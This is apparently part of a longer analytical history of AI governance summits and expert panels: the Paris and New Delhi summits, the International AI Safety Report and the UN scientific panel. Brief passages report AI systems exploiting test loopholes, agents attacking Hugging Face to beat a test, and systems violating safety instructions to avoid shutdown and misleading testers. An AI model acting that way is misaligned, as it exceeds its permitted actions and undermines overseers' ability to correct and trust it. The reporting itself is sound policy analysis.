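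Researchers and advocates who cared most about present harms gave the Paris summit mixed reviews. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp said that the environmental impact of AI had become a permanent part of international politics, but their headline included the words "a missed opportunity?" A contributor to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* thought that governments had failed to confront the deep global inequalities that AI was contributing to. The political philosopher Rob Reich, in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, saw a turn from risk and safety towards opportunity and national self-interest. If Reich is right, researchers focused on present harms and those focused on safety both lost ground in Paris to governments that wanted to promote AI.

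### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Heads of state, policymakers and the chiefs of large technology companies attended. More than 100 countries sent representatives, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), and Oneindia put attendance at more than 500,000.

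A crowd of that size must have been mostly visitors rather than invited experts. The list of endorsing countries is complete, but the Indian government does not seem to have published a list separating visitors from experts, so it is impossible to say how many places went to AI safety researchers, ethicists, unions or anyone else.

The hosts organised the summit around seven themes, which they called chakras: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources, and economic growth. The Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) covers each theme and notes several voluntary schemes. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories supported "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy. They also recognised AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, and the need to retrain workers.

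The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "bias", "privacy" or "rights". Anyone who thought the Paris statement lacked substance on severe risk has more reason to object to this one, which does not even mention what governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul.

A country with little computing power and few AI specialists could argue that its greatest danger is being left out of AI development and use. The signatories called affordable access critical to every country's ability to develop and use AI for its citizens. None of the earlier panels had treated lack of access as a leading risk, possibly in part because nearly all their members came from rich countries. But a government can worry about both access and misuse, and India had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which covered both.

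Participants in New Delhi had as little influence on the declaration as those in Paris. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a version dated 10 February, six days before the summit opened, differs from the final text only in a few small corrections and the missing list of signatories. Like France, India used its summit to raise money, and it secured investment pledges of more than 200 billion dollars.

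### The same governments, four different texts

The table shows which risks governments named in each summit's main statements. The Seoul column combines the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement.

| Risk | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for attacks or weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bias | Yes | No | No | No |
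| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| False or misleading content | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Effects on work | In passing | In passing | Yes | Training only |
| Market concentration | No | No | Yes | No |
| Energy use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The state of AI cannot explain this pattern, because governments wrote less about misuse and loss of control between 2023 and 2026 even as models became much more capable. Members of the AI100 panels, by contrast, took such risks more seriously as AI advanced.

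Changes in who took part do not explain it well either. Twenty-nine signatories, counting the EU, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. All but two, Nigeria and Türkiye, also endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains no warning. Some of the same experts kept attending too. The Future of Life Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, were on the lists for Bletchley and Seoul, and their leading figures went to Paris.

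That leaves the host as the best explanation. Each host chose the summit's title and themes and prepared a draft that suited its purposes. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on safety, while Macron and the Indian government wanted investment and wider use of AI. Experts could discuss loss of control at a round table at Bletchley, but in Paris they had to go to a side event.

The host's influence is hard to separate from other changes at the same time. In January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, Donald Trump returned to office in the United States and began to undo his predecessor's AI policy. Any host that year would have found it harder to get American support for a text about risk. Britain's approach also changed, though no new host had prompted it. Its government had founded the AI Safety Institute at the time of Bletchley, and days after Paris it renamed it the AI Security Institute.

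The New Delhi declaration also had more backers than Bletchley's 29. By 24 February there were 91, including China, Russia, Iran, Britain and the United States, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A text that all of them will accept is bound to be vaguer. But the hosts chose to invite so many governments, and China's signature at Bletchley shows that rivals could agree to name severe risks when the host put them in the draft.

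The statements are also poor evidence of what the experts at these summits believed, because governments negotiated them and no host asked the other guests to sign. Officials published summaries of the discussions at Bletchley, where guests raised several subjects that the declaration barely mentions, such as a pause in frontier development and the concentration of power in a few companies. There seems to be no comparable official record of the discussions in Paris or New Delhi.

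## The International AI Safety Report, 2024–2026

The governments at Bletchley Park also agreed to back a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Bengio, who spoke at the Senate's forum on risk a month later, has chaired every edition. His team published an interim report in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, and two short updates between the full reports.

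In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration. Both bodies aim to tell governments what the evidence supports without telling them what to do. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, but no government approves Bengio's report.

### Who holds the pen

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, sets out the rules. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on the report's scope and wording. A secretariat in the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) advises on recruitment and collects comments. It also includes staff from Bengio's institute, Mila.

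Governments hold seats on a separate body, the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to the Bletchley summit nominates one member, as do the United Nations, the European Union (EU) and, since the 2025 edition, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Members comment on drafts and meet at least twice for each report. If they cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their objections printed in a footnote or appendix.

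A seat on this panel therefore carries less power than one on the European Commission's expert group, which worked by consensus and whose members could change the text by threatening to resign. A government that dislikes Bengio's draft can only complain or withdraw its name. The United States withdrew its name in 2026, after commenting on earlier drafts.

Outside organisations also review drafts. For the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest and consulted very few civil society groups because time was short. He then opened the process to both. The January 2025 edition credits 19 civil society and 14 industry reviewers. The 2026 edition credits 30 civil society and 18 industry reviewers, the latter including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and, for the first time, OpenAI. The civil society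 list is loose enough to include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies. Neither edition lists a trade union or a consumer organisation.

### The writers

The table covers everyone with a writing role except Bengio. The rosters list employers but not fields, so the field labels are rough and based on the writers' training and published work.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
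|---|---|---|
| **Employer type** | | |
| Universities and research institutes | 20 | 18 |
| AI safety organisations | 4 | 8 |
| Other think tanks and research groups | 5 | 4 |
| Public bodies | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 2 |
| **Field** | | |
| Computer science and AI | 18 | 11 |
| Economics | 2 | 2 |
| Life sciences | 1 | 2 |
| Philosophy, policy and other social sciences | 9 | 18 |
| **Total** | **30** | **33** |

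University researchers were the largest group of writers in both reports, but the number from AI safety organisations doubled from four to eight. In 2025, two of the four came from the KIRA Center, a German non-profit, one from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and one from Concordia AI in China. Each of these organisations supplied one writer in 2026, when four others joined them. Apollo Research, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how companies manage risk, supplied one writer each. Forethought, which studies how society could cope with very rapid progress in AI, supplied two. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development, and Telic Research are harder to classify. Counting both as safety organisations would raise the totals to six and ten.

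Three of these organisations (SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience) also reviewed the 2026 edition, so some of the outside comments came from the writers' colleagues.

The share of computer scientists among the writers fell from three fifths to a third in 2026. Several writers could be classified differently, but even if four of the 2026 writers counted here under policy were counted as computer scientists, computer scientists would still be a minority. There were few economists both times, although every edition has a section on jobs.

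In 2025 the lead writer was Daniel Privitera, who ran the KIRA Center, and the scientific lead was Sören Mindermann, who worked at Mila. In 2026 the two lead writers were Stephen Clare, who was independent, and Carina Prunkl, a philosopher at the French institute Inria. Seven more people led chapters or served as core writers, and two of them came from safety organisations.

Bengio also recruited people who disagreed with the emphasis at Bletchley. Deborah Raji and Chinasa Okolo, who had signed the attendees' statement asking governments to focus on existing harms, wrote for the first two editions. Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, who also signed it, have been senior advisers throughout. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, has too, and Daron Acemoglu was a senior adviser for both full reports. Nobody with a writing role in either full report listed an AI company as an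 employer.

### The government nominees

The 2026 column counts the advisory panel from the nearest roster, the UK government's July 2025 notice *International AI Safety Report*, which left the Australian and Philippine seats open. Australia later nominated Liming Zhu of CSIRO, its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). The column adds Zhu and removes the American member.

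| Employer type | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, public agencies and international organisations | 18 | 17 |
| Universities and research institutes | 8 | 8 |
| Companies | 3 | 2 |
| Advisory or policy bodies close to government | 4 | 4 |
| Not identified | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **33** | **32** |

More than half of the nominees were officials. Some were also scientists, including Canada's chief science adviser and the chief scientific adviser of Britain's technology ministry, while others ran innovation agencies or worked on foreign relations or law in ministries. The distinction between official and researcher is not always clear. The interim report lists Andrea Monti, Italy's nominee, under a university, but eight months later he was listed as a government legal expert. About 14 members of each panel were computer scientists or AI researchers.

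Bengio, the chair, excluded private companies from the interim report, but countries could still nominate people who worked for them. Hiroaki Kitano, a senior executive at Sony, held Japan's seat, and the Mexican and Philippine nominees also came from companies.

The United States still had a seat on the panel in late 2025. In a November update, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) described a panel drawn from 30 countries. In February, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) counted 29 countries in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

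### From thirteen risks to eight

All three editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from any one system. The table shows which risks had their own section.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content used for fraud and abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
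| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreliable systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Global divide in AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Market concentration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environmental damage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
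| Loss of human autonomy | No | No | Yes |

The first two editions cover the same 13 risks. The January 2025 edition is the broadest treatment of AI risk by any panel in this history, and the only one to discuss both copyright and biological weapons at length. In 2024 Bengio had chosen the global divide and the environment for fuller treatment in the next edition. His team expanded both subjects in that edition but dropped them a year later.

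For the risks that stayed in the report, the text changed mostly because AI had changed. On biological weapons, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) cited one company that had raised its own assessment of the danger from "low" to "medium". A year later, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

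Even the 2025 edition was out of date when it appeared. The writers had stopped collecting evidence on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI reported early results from a model called o3 before the report was published. Bengio added a note saying that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought one of those results was out of reach.

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The 2025 edition reported a broad consensus that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) repeated that judgement but added that systems were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging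 Face while trying to beat a test. The attack probably does not meet the report's strict definition of loss of control, since the activity subsided, but it came from the kind of behaviour the report had described.

### The reasons for a narrower scope

After "extensive consultation", Bengio and colleagues say, they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They give two reasons. First, policymakers face what they call an evidence dilemma: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The dilemma is sharpest where the science is thinnest, so a careful review is most useful there. Second, they wanted to complement other assessments, above all the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio now co-chairs.

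British officials used the second argument in 2023, when they left bias and misinformation to other bodies. It has the same weakness here, because the UN panel had not published anything when the report appeared.

The first reason does not explain which sections were cut. The 2025 edition listed scams, fake intimate images, biased outputs, unreliable answers and violations of privacy as well-established harms. If strong evidence were grounds for removal, all five should have lost their sections, but only bias and privacy did. AI's energy and water use also grows with the largest models, so environmental damage could reasonably count as a risk at the frontier. A footnote lists bias, the environment, privacy and copyright as topics the 2025 edition covered, but it omits the global divide and market concentration, which also lost their sections.

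The changes in writers closely match the changes in subjects. Of the 30 writers of 2025, 13 wrote again in 2026. Those who left include Emma Strubell, who studies the energy that AI models use, Shayne Longpre, who studies the data that companies train them on, Hoda Heidari, who works on fairness, and Raji. Prunkl, who joined as a lead writer, had published on AI and human autonomy, the only new subject. The chair decides both the scope and the writers, and a report that no longer covers the environment doesn't need a specialist in it, so the chair probably chose the scope first and then writers to suit it.

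Bengio's views do not explain the change either, since he was already warning about loss of control when he oversaw the broad editions of 2024 and 2025. But by 2026 the setting had changed. The United Nations had created its panel, and the British government had announced that the renamed institute, which houses the secretariat, would no longer focus on bias. The writers say they had full discretion over the content, and there is no evidence that the secretariat pressed them. Still, a convenor can influence a report through the staff it pays, even without giving instructions.

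### How the writers handle disagreement

The rules require the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. In a typical passage, the 2025 edition reports that experts are far apart on whether people could lose control of AI in the next few years. One group finds the idea far-fetched, another expects it to happen, and a third thinks the chance is modest but worth taking seriously because the damage could be so great.

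This is fair to all three positions, but it leaves out how many experts hold each one, who they are and what evidence would change their minds. In the interim report, Bengio and colleagues explained the causes of disagreement better, tracing differences over future risks to different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what steps society would take to limit the dangers, and how well those steps would work. Two experts could therefore agree about the technology but disagree about the risk because one trusts governments more.

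The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers jobs in more detail. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others argue that widespread automation could cut employment and wages considerably. Early evidence in the report showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton University computer scientist who wrote for both full reports, defends the approach. Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, quotes him as saying that just setting out where experts disagree is helpful, because those areas often need more work. Kapoor is not an ally of the safety movement, and he complained in the same interview that debate had shifted from evidence towards speculation about existential risk.

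As a writer, Kapoor could shape the report in a way that panel members could not. He led the section on open models, which anyone can download and modify. He argued that they should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much danger they add to what people can already do. For example, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shown in 2023 that a chatbot could supply information useful for making a bioweapon, but according to Kapoor all of it was on Wikipedia. The 2025 edition says that a high-level consensus had formed around judging open models this way.

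Formal dissent has been rare. Only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, had objections printed in the interim report. He thought the tone was excessively negative and feared that policymakers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to pre-deployment human rights assessments a significant omission. The writers seem to have accepted his point about tone. In 2025 they warned that uncertainty could lead to fatalism, and listed among their key findings that people's choices will determine AI's future. But in 2026 they included human rights among the broader concerns they were leaving to other assessments. Neither full report lists an appendix of differing views.

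### Objections to "general-purpose AI" and "safety"

All three editions cover only general-purpose AI. In 2025, Bengio's team explained that this kind of AI had progressed fastest and that researchers had studied its risks less. The team accepted that narrow AI, which does one task, can also cause biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical advice, but left it out, along with autonomous weapons, saying that other forums cover such topics. Bengio had earlier called the restriction the right decision, while conceding that it is hard to define any type of AI precisely.

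The most detailed criticism of the first full report, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), came out a week after it. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, draws on system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise in complex systems such as aircraft. He argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, its rules and the people it affects, and never to a model alone. The report instead defines the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

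Dobbe thinks this confuses safety with reliability. A face recognition system can work perfectly and do serious harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet flying is safe because pilots know how to respond. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can specify what counts as safe for a system with no particular use. He therefore thinks engineers should often build something simpler in critical settings.

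He also objects to the heading "unintended harm" for malfunctions, because once researchers have documented a failure, developers can foresee it and should be responsible for preventing it, even if users do not intend or expect it. He points out that the writers do not explain how they chose their list of risks or whether it is complete.

Dobbe attributes the technical framing to the dominance of computer scientists and software engineers in AI. The 2025 roster supports his explanation, since these groups made up about three fifths of the writers. The 2026 edition fits it less well. Computer scientists had become a minority of the writers, but the report still focused on general-purpose AI and emphasized what the most capable models can do. The writers' assignment, to assess the safety of advanced AI, seems to have influenced the framing of that edition more than their fields did.

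His conclusion that general-purpose AI cannot be safe is also stronger than his argument. He shows that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use, but that does not make evidence about models useless. Whether a model can give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon matters in nearly any setting, and testing the model is a sensible way to find out.

Bengio's team does not appear to have answered Dobbe point by point, but some changes in the 2026 edition resemble a reply. The chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" became "Risk management", with new sections on institutional obstacles and on making society more resilient. Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with him on how to find hazards in AI systems, joined as a core writer. The writers now explain why they narrowed the list of risks, but not whom they consulted or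 how they weighed one risk against another.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) argues that African perspectives have had little influence on international AI safety work, and calls for tests of AI in more than 25 African languages and for policies that start from the rights of the people most exposed to economic harm. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have had seats on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel since 2024, but no writer of either full report listed an African employer. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped the section on the global divide, though they noted that AI performs worse in languages that are rare in its training data and that probably fewer than 10 per cent of people use it across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

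## The United Nations AI panels, 2023–2026

The United Nations (UN) has convened two expert panels on AI, both with members from every region. The High-level Advisory Body on AI worked from October 2023 to September 2024 and advised on how governments should cooperate. One of its proposals led to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has met since March 2026 and assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks.

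### The Advisory Body and its list of the vulnerable

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, appointed the 39 members of the Advisory Body a few days before the Bletchley summit. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, the Spanish government's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a Google executive who had attended the Puerto Rico conference in 2015. Other members from companies were Mira Murati of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Jaan Tallinn came from the AI safety community, and Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake came from the AI ethics community. Virginia Dignum, who had reportedly threatened to leave the European Commission's group over long-term risks, was also a member.

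*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Advisory Body's final report, sorted risks by who or what is vulnerable to them: individuals, politics and society, the economy, or the environment. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio's team, instead sorts risks by cause, so a bioweapon made with AI's help counts as malicious use and a wrong medical answer as a malfunction. In the Advisory Body's scheme, both could count as harm to individuals. That scheme draws attention to people who can go unnoticed in a list of causes, such as a minority that a system treats unfairly. It suits loss of control less well, because that risk threatens everybody rather than a particular group.

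In May 2024 the UN technology envoy's office, which supported the body, surveyed nearly 350 AI experts from 68 countries. More than 70 per cent were concerned that AI would increasingly damage reliable information over the next 18 months. Similar shares were concerned about the concentration of wealth and power, and about governments' use of AI in war. Governments excluded war from the Scientific Panel's work when they set it up a year later.

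### A resolution that left the rules open

The *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI traces the panel to the Advisory Body's report and to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that governments adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly established the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 and asked it for an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. The panel presents this report at a new meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and may publish shorter "thematic briefs" between annual reports.

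The consensus came after a dispute about who might influence the panel. Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies and from the UN, whose agencies compete for mandates and donors' money. Governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies, but the office now coordinates it with staff from other agencies.

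Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text. The Scientific Panel's experts had to write their own rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decision-making, which in the IPCC are decided by a plenary of member states. They had to do so quickly because they report every year, while an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed that an advisory council review each report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy, but the Assembly did not create one.

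### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The UN opened a call for candidates on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for every seat. The UN says it assessed their expertise, then considered the range of disciplines, regional and gender balance, and the inclusion of developing countries. It also gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. It does not explain how it weighed these criteria. No more than two members could share a nationality. The final list had 19 women and 21 men.

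Guterres recommended 40 people for the 40 seats, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, so the General Assembly had no other candidates to choose from. In February 2026 it approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two Americans on the list took their seats despite the US vote. Euronews (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that the panel would let all countries, whatever their technological capacity, engage "on an equal footing". Members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

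### Thirty-seven nationalities and one dominant field

The table counts the 40 from the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, using each person's main post.

| | Members |
|---|---|
| **Field** | |
| Computer science and AI | 32 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |
| Law and AI governance | 1 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Social research on children and digital media | 1 |
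| **Employer type** | |
| Universities and research institutes | 26 |
| Companies | 7 |
| Public research bodies | 3 |
| News organisations | 1 |
| Other non-profits | 1 |
| Not stated | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Computer scientists and AI researchers hold 80 per cent of the seats. This count includes Haitao Song and Awa Bousso Dramé, whose biographies call them AI experts without naming a discipline. Counting both under other fields would lower the share to 75 per cent. Either figure is close to the 76 per cent on the 2016 AI100 panel, whose organisers admitted that its range of fields was too narrow. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, only a third of the writers were computer scientists.

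The eight others are Maria Ressa, a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize; Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who also sat on the European Commission's group; Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online; the physician Bilal Mateen; the physicists Melahat Bilge Demirköz and Román Orús; the economist Leslie Teo; and Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI governance. No biography lists a trade union, a consumer organisation or a civil rights group as an employer.

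The members are much more varied by country than by discipline. They have 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Eight members come from African countries, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda. The UN set a numerical limit on members of the same nationality but not on members from the same discipline, which probably explains much of the difference.

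Some members, however, work outside their home countries. Four of the eight Africans have their main posts in Europe or North America: Tegawendé Bissyandé in Luxembourg, Mennatallah El-Assady in Zurich, Rita Orji in Canada and Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton. Eight of the 40 members hold posts at American universities, although the UN lists only two as Americans. The members working abroad may know their home countries' problems well, but they share employers, funders and conferences with the researchers who already dominate the field.

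The computer scientists also work on different subjects, which a count by field does not show. Aleksandra Korolova studies AI's effects on society, Hoda Heidari works on fairness, Anna Korhonen on language technology, and Qinghua Lu on engineering AI systems responsibly. El-Assady told UN News (2026) that the panel was "not just focusing on AI as a mathematical or algorithmic field". Bengio is the member most clearly identified with the AI safety community. He is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI.

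Seven members work mainly for companies:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare work at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta and works on alignment and the democratic governance of frontier AI.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of the software company Salesforce and also a Stanford professor.
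- Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank.
- Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, which combines quantum computing and AI.
- Awa Bousso Dramé runs CoastGIS, which advises governments and international organisations.

The first four are the members who, by Oweke's count, work mainly for big American technology firms. He notes that some of these firms have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. Several members from universities have also founded companies, and Jian Wang, who directs a research laboratory in China, founded Alibaba Cloud. No biography lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

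### What the panel reported in July 2026

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. Over the next three months they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva.

The panel grouped its detailed findings into seven domains. The table lists the main risks in each domain and the members whose biographies fit it. These matches are inferences, because the panel does not say who drafted which part.

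| Domain | Main risks | Members with related work |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Tests that lag behind AI; fluent but false answers | Schölkopf |
| Science, health, education, agriculture | Tools that fail in unfamiliar settings; weaker learning | Mateen, Nakatumba Nabende |
| Economy | Lost jobs; gains that go to a few firms | Teo |
| Security, systems, environment | Cyberattacks; deception; loss of control; energy and water use | Bengio, Lu, Rokach |
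| Human rights, information, democracy | Disinformation; surveillance; concentrated power | Ressa, Coeckelbergh |
| Culture, autonomy, child safety | Neglected languages; sexual abuse images; dependence on chatbots | Livingstone, Korhonen |
| Governance and reliability | Untested rules; weak oversight of AI agents | Heidari, Neznamov |

The panel warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It said novices might use AI for biological or cyber attacks. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and some could recognise a test and mislead the people running it. The panel found that existing oversight could not adequately manage loss of control. Developers were reportedly using AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and the panel noted that some forecasters expected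 this to speed up AI progress and make loss of control more likely. This scenario resembles the intelligence explosion that the AAAI panel had doubted in 2009.

It described present harms in more detail. Images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South had been turned into sexualised deepfakes. Chatbots that flatter users and agree with them had reinforced suicidal thoughts, and the panel recounted the death of a 14-year-old boy. Machine translation had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel took this difference as a sign that institutions influence how AI affects jobs.

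The panel wrote only a few sentences about discrimination by biased systems and did not discuss hiring software, lending or predictive policing. Its mandate did not cover military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons.

### Did the members bring their own subjects?

The panel drew on some of its members' own work. Its explanation of why chatbots produce fluent falsehoods, which includes a full-page illustration, comes from an article that Bernhard Schölkopf co-wrote. Its estimate that more than 1,000 neglected languages are ready for inclusion in AI systems comes from a paper by Korhonen and colleagues. The panel also took the "evidence dilemma" from Bengio's International AI Safety Report.

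In its FAQ, the UN suggested that the panel might cover safe systems, open-source AI, human oversight, human rights, and the economic, cultural and linguistic effects of AI. The panel's attention to neglected languages could therefore have come from this list alone. Children and disinformation were not on the list, yet each takes up much of a domain. They are the subjects of Livingstone and Ressa, two of the eight members from outside computing. These few members could not have guaranteed that coverage without the agreement of a panel full of computer scientists, but it is hard to imagine a panel without Livingstone or someone like her writing so much on children's rights.

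The panel's coverage did not always match its members' expertise. Although Heidari works on fairness, the panel said little about discrimination. It had only one economist but reviewed forecasts about productivity and wages in detail.

Bengio led both the UN report and the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, within five months of each other, so the chair's views and the state of AI can explain little of the difference between them. The UN report covered bias, the global divide, market concentration, the environment and privacy, all of which had lost their sections in the February report. The UN panel had different members and a broader charge, and Bengio's team had counted on that broader charge when it narrowed the February report.

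### How the panel handled disagreement

The General Assembly asked the panel to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. In the preliminary report, the members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings and add that nobody has to endorse every point. The report contains no dissenting note or named objection. By contrast, the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report included the specific objections of Ireland's nominee.

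The panel records disagreements among outside researchers more fully on some subjects than on others. On the economy, it presents both cautious forecasts, in which AI adds less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, and a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages collapse. It notes that experts disagree about how much AI influenced recent elections. It gives no comparable range of opinion on loss of control. The panel includes attacks with biological weapons, but not loss of control, among the subjects on which it says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

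A tight schedule may explain some of this. Forty people who had never worked together had three months to write about seven domains, and negotiating the wording of a minority view takes time. Still, the panel included Bengio and researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind, and they probably did not all agree about how serious the danger was.

### The critics and the UN's answers

A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* how anyone could check that the panel was independent of companies and governments. Dignum disclosed that she had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel.

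Tucker and colleagues' strongest point concerns funding and conflicts of interest. The panel named its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But it gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They noted that the European Medicines Agency lets the public search its experts' declarations, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a committee review them. They wanted the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that could exclude members from decisions where they had a conflict. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money.

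The UN requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. As UN "experts on mission", they have also promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. These rules help the UN manage conflicts of interest but don't reveal them to outsiders. The members' biographies, for example, don't show whether a member holds shares in an AI company.

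Tucker and colleagues were unsure whether states could filter the panel's reports, as they can when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The UN states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. However, governments can also influence a panel through its membership. Governments could nominate candidates, and some members advise their own governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission.

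Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel put frontier AI and catastrophe first and gave the harms of existing systems "much thinner treatment", without explaining how it chose its priorities. They thought the emphasis mirrored the research of some prominent members. They are right that the report treats discrimination thinly and doesn't explain its priorities. Their objection is less convincing for present harms in general, which take up far more of the report than loss of control does. The UN's presentation may have encouraged the criticism, since its web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* gives the "central warning" as the failure of safeguards to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

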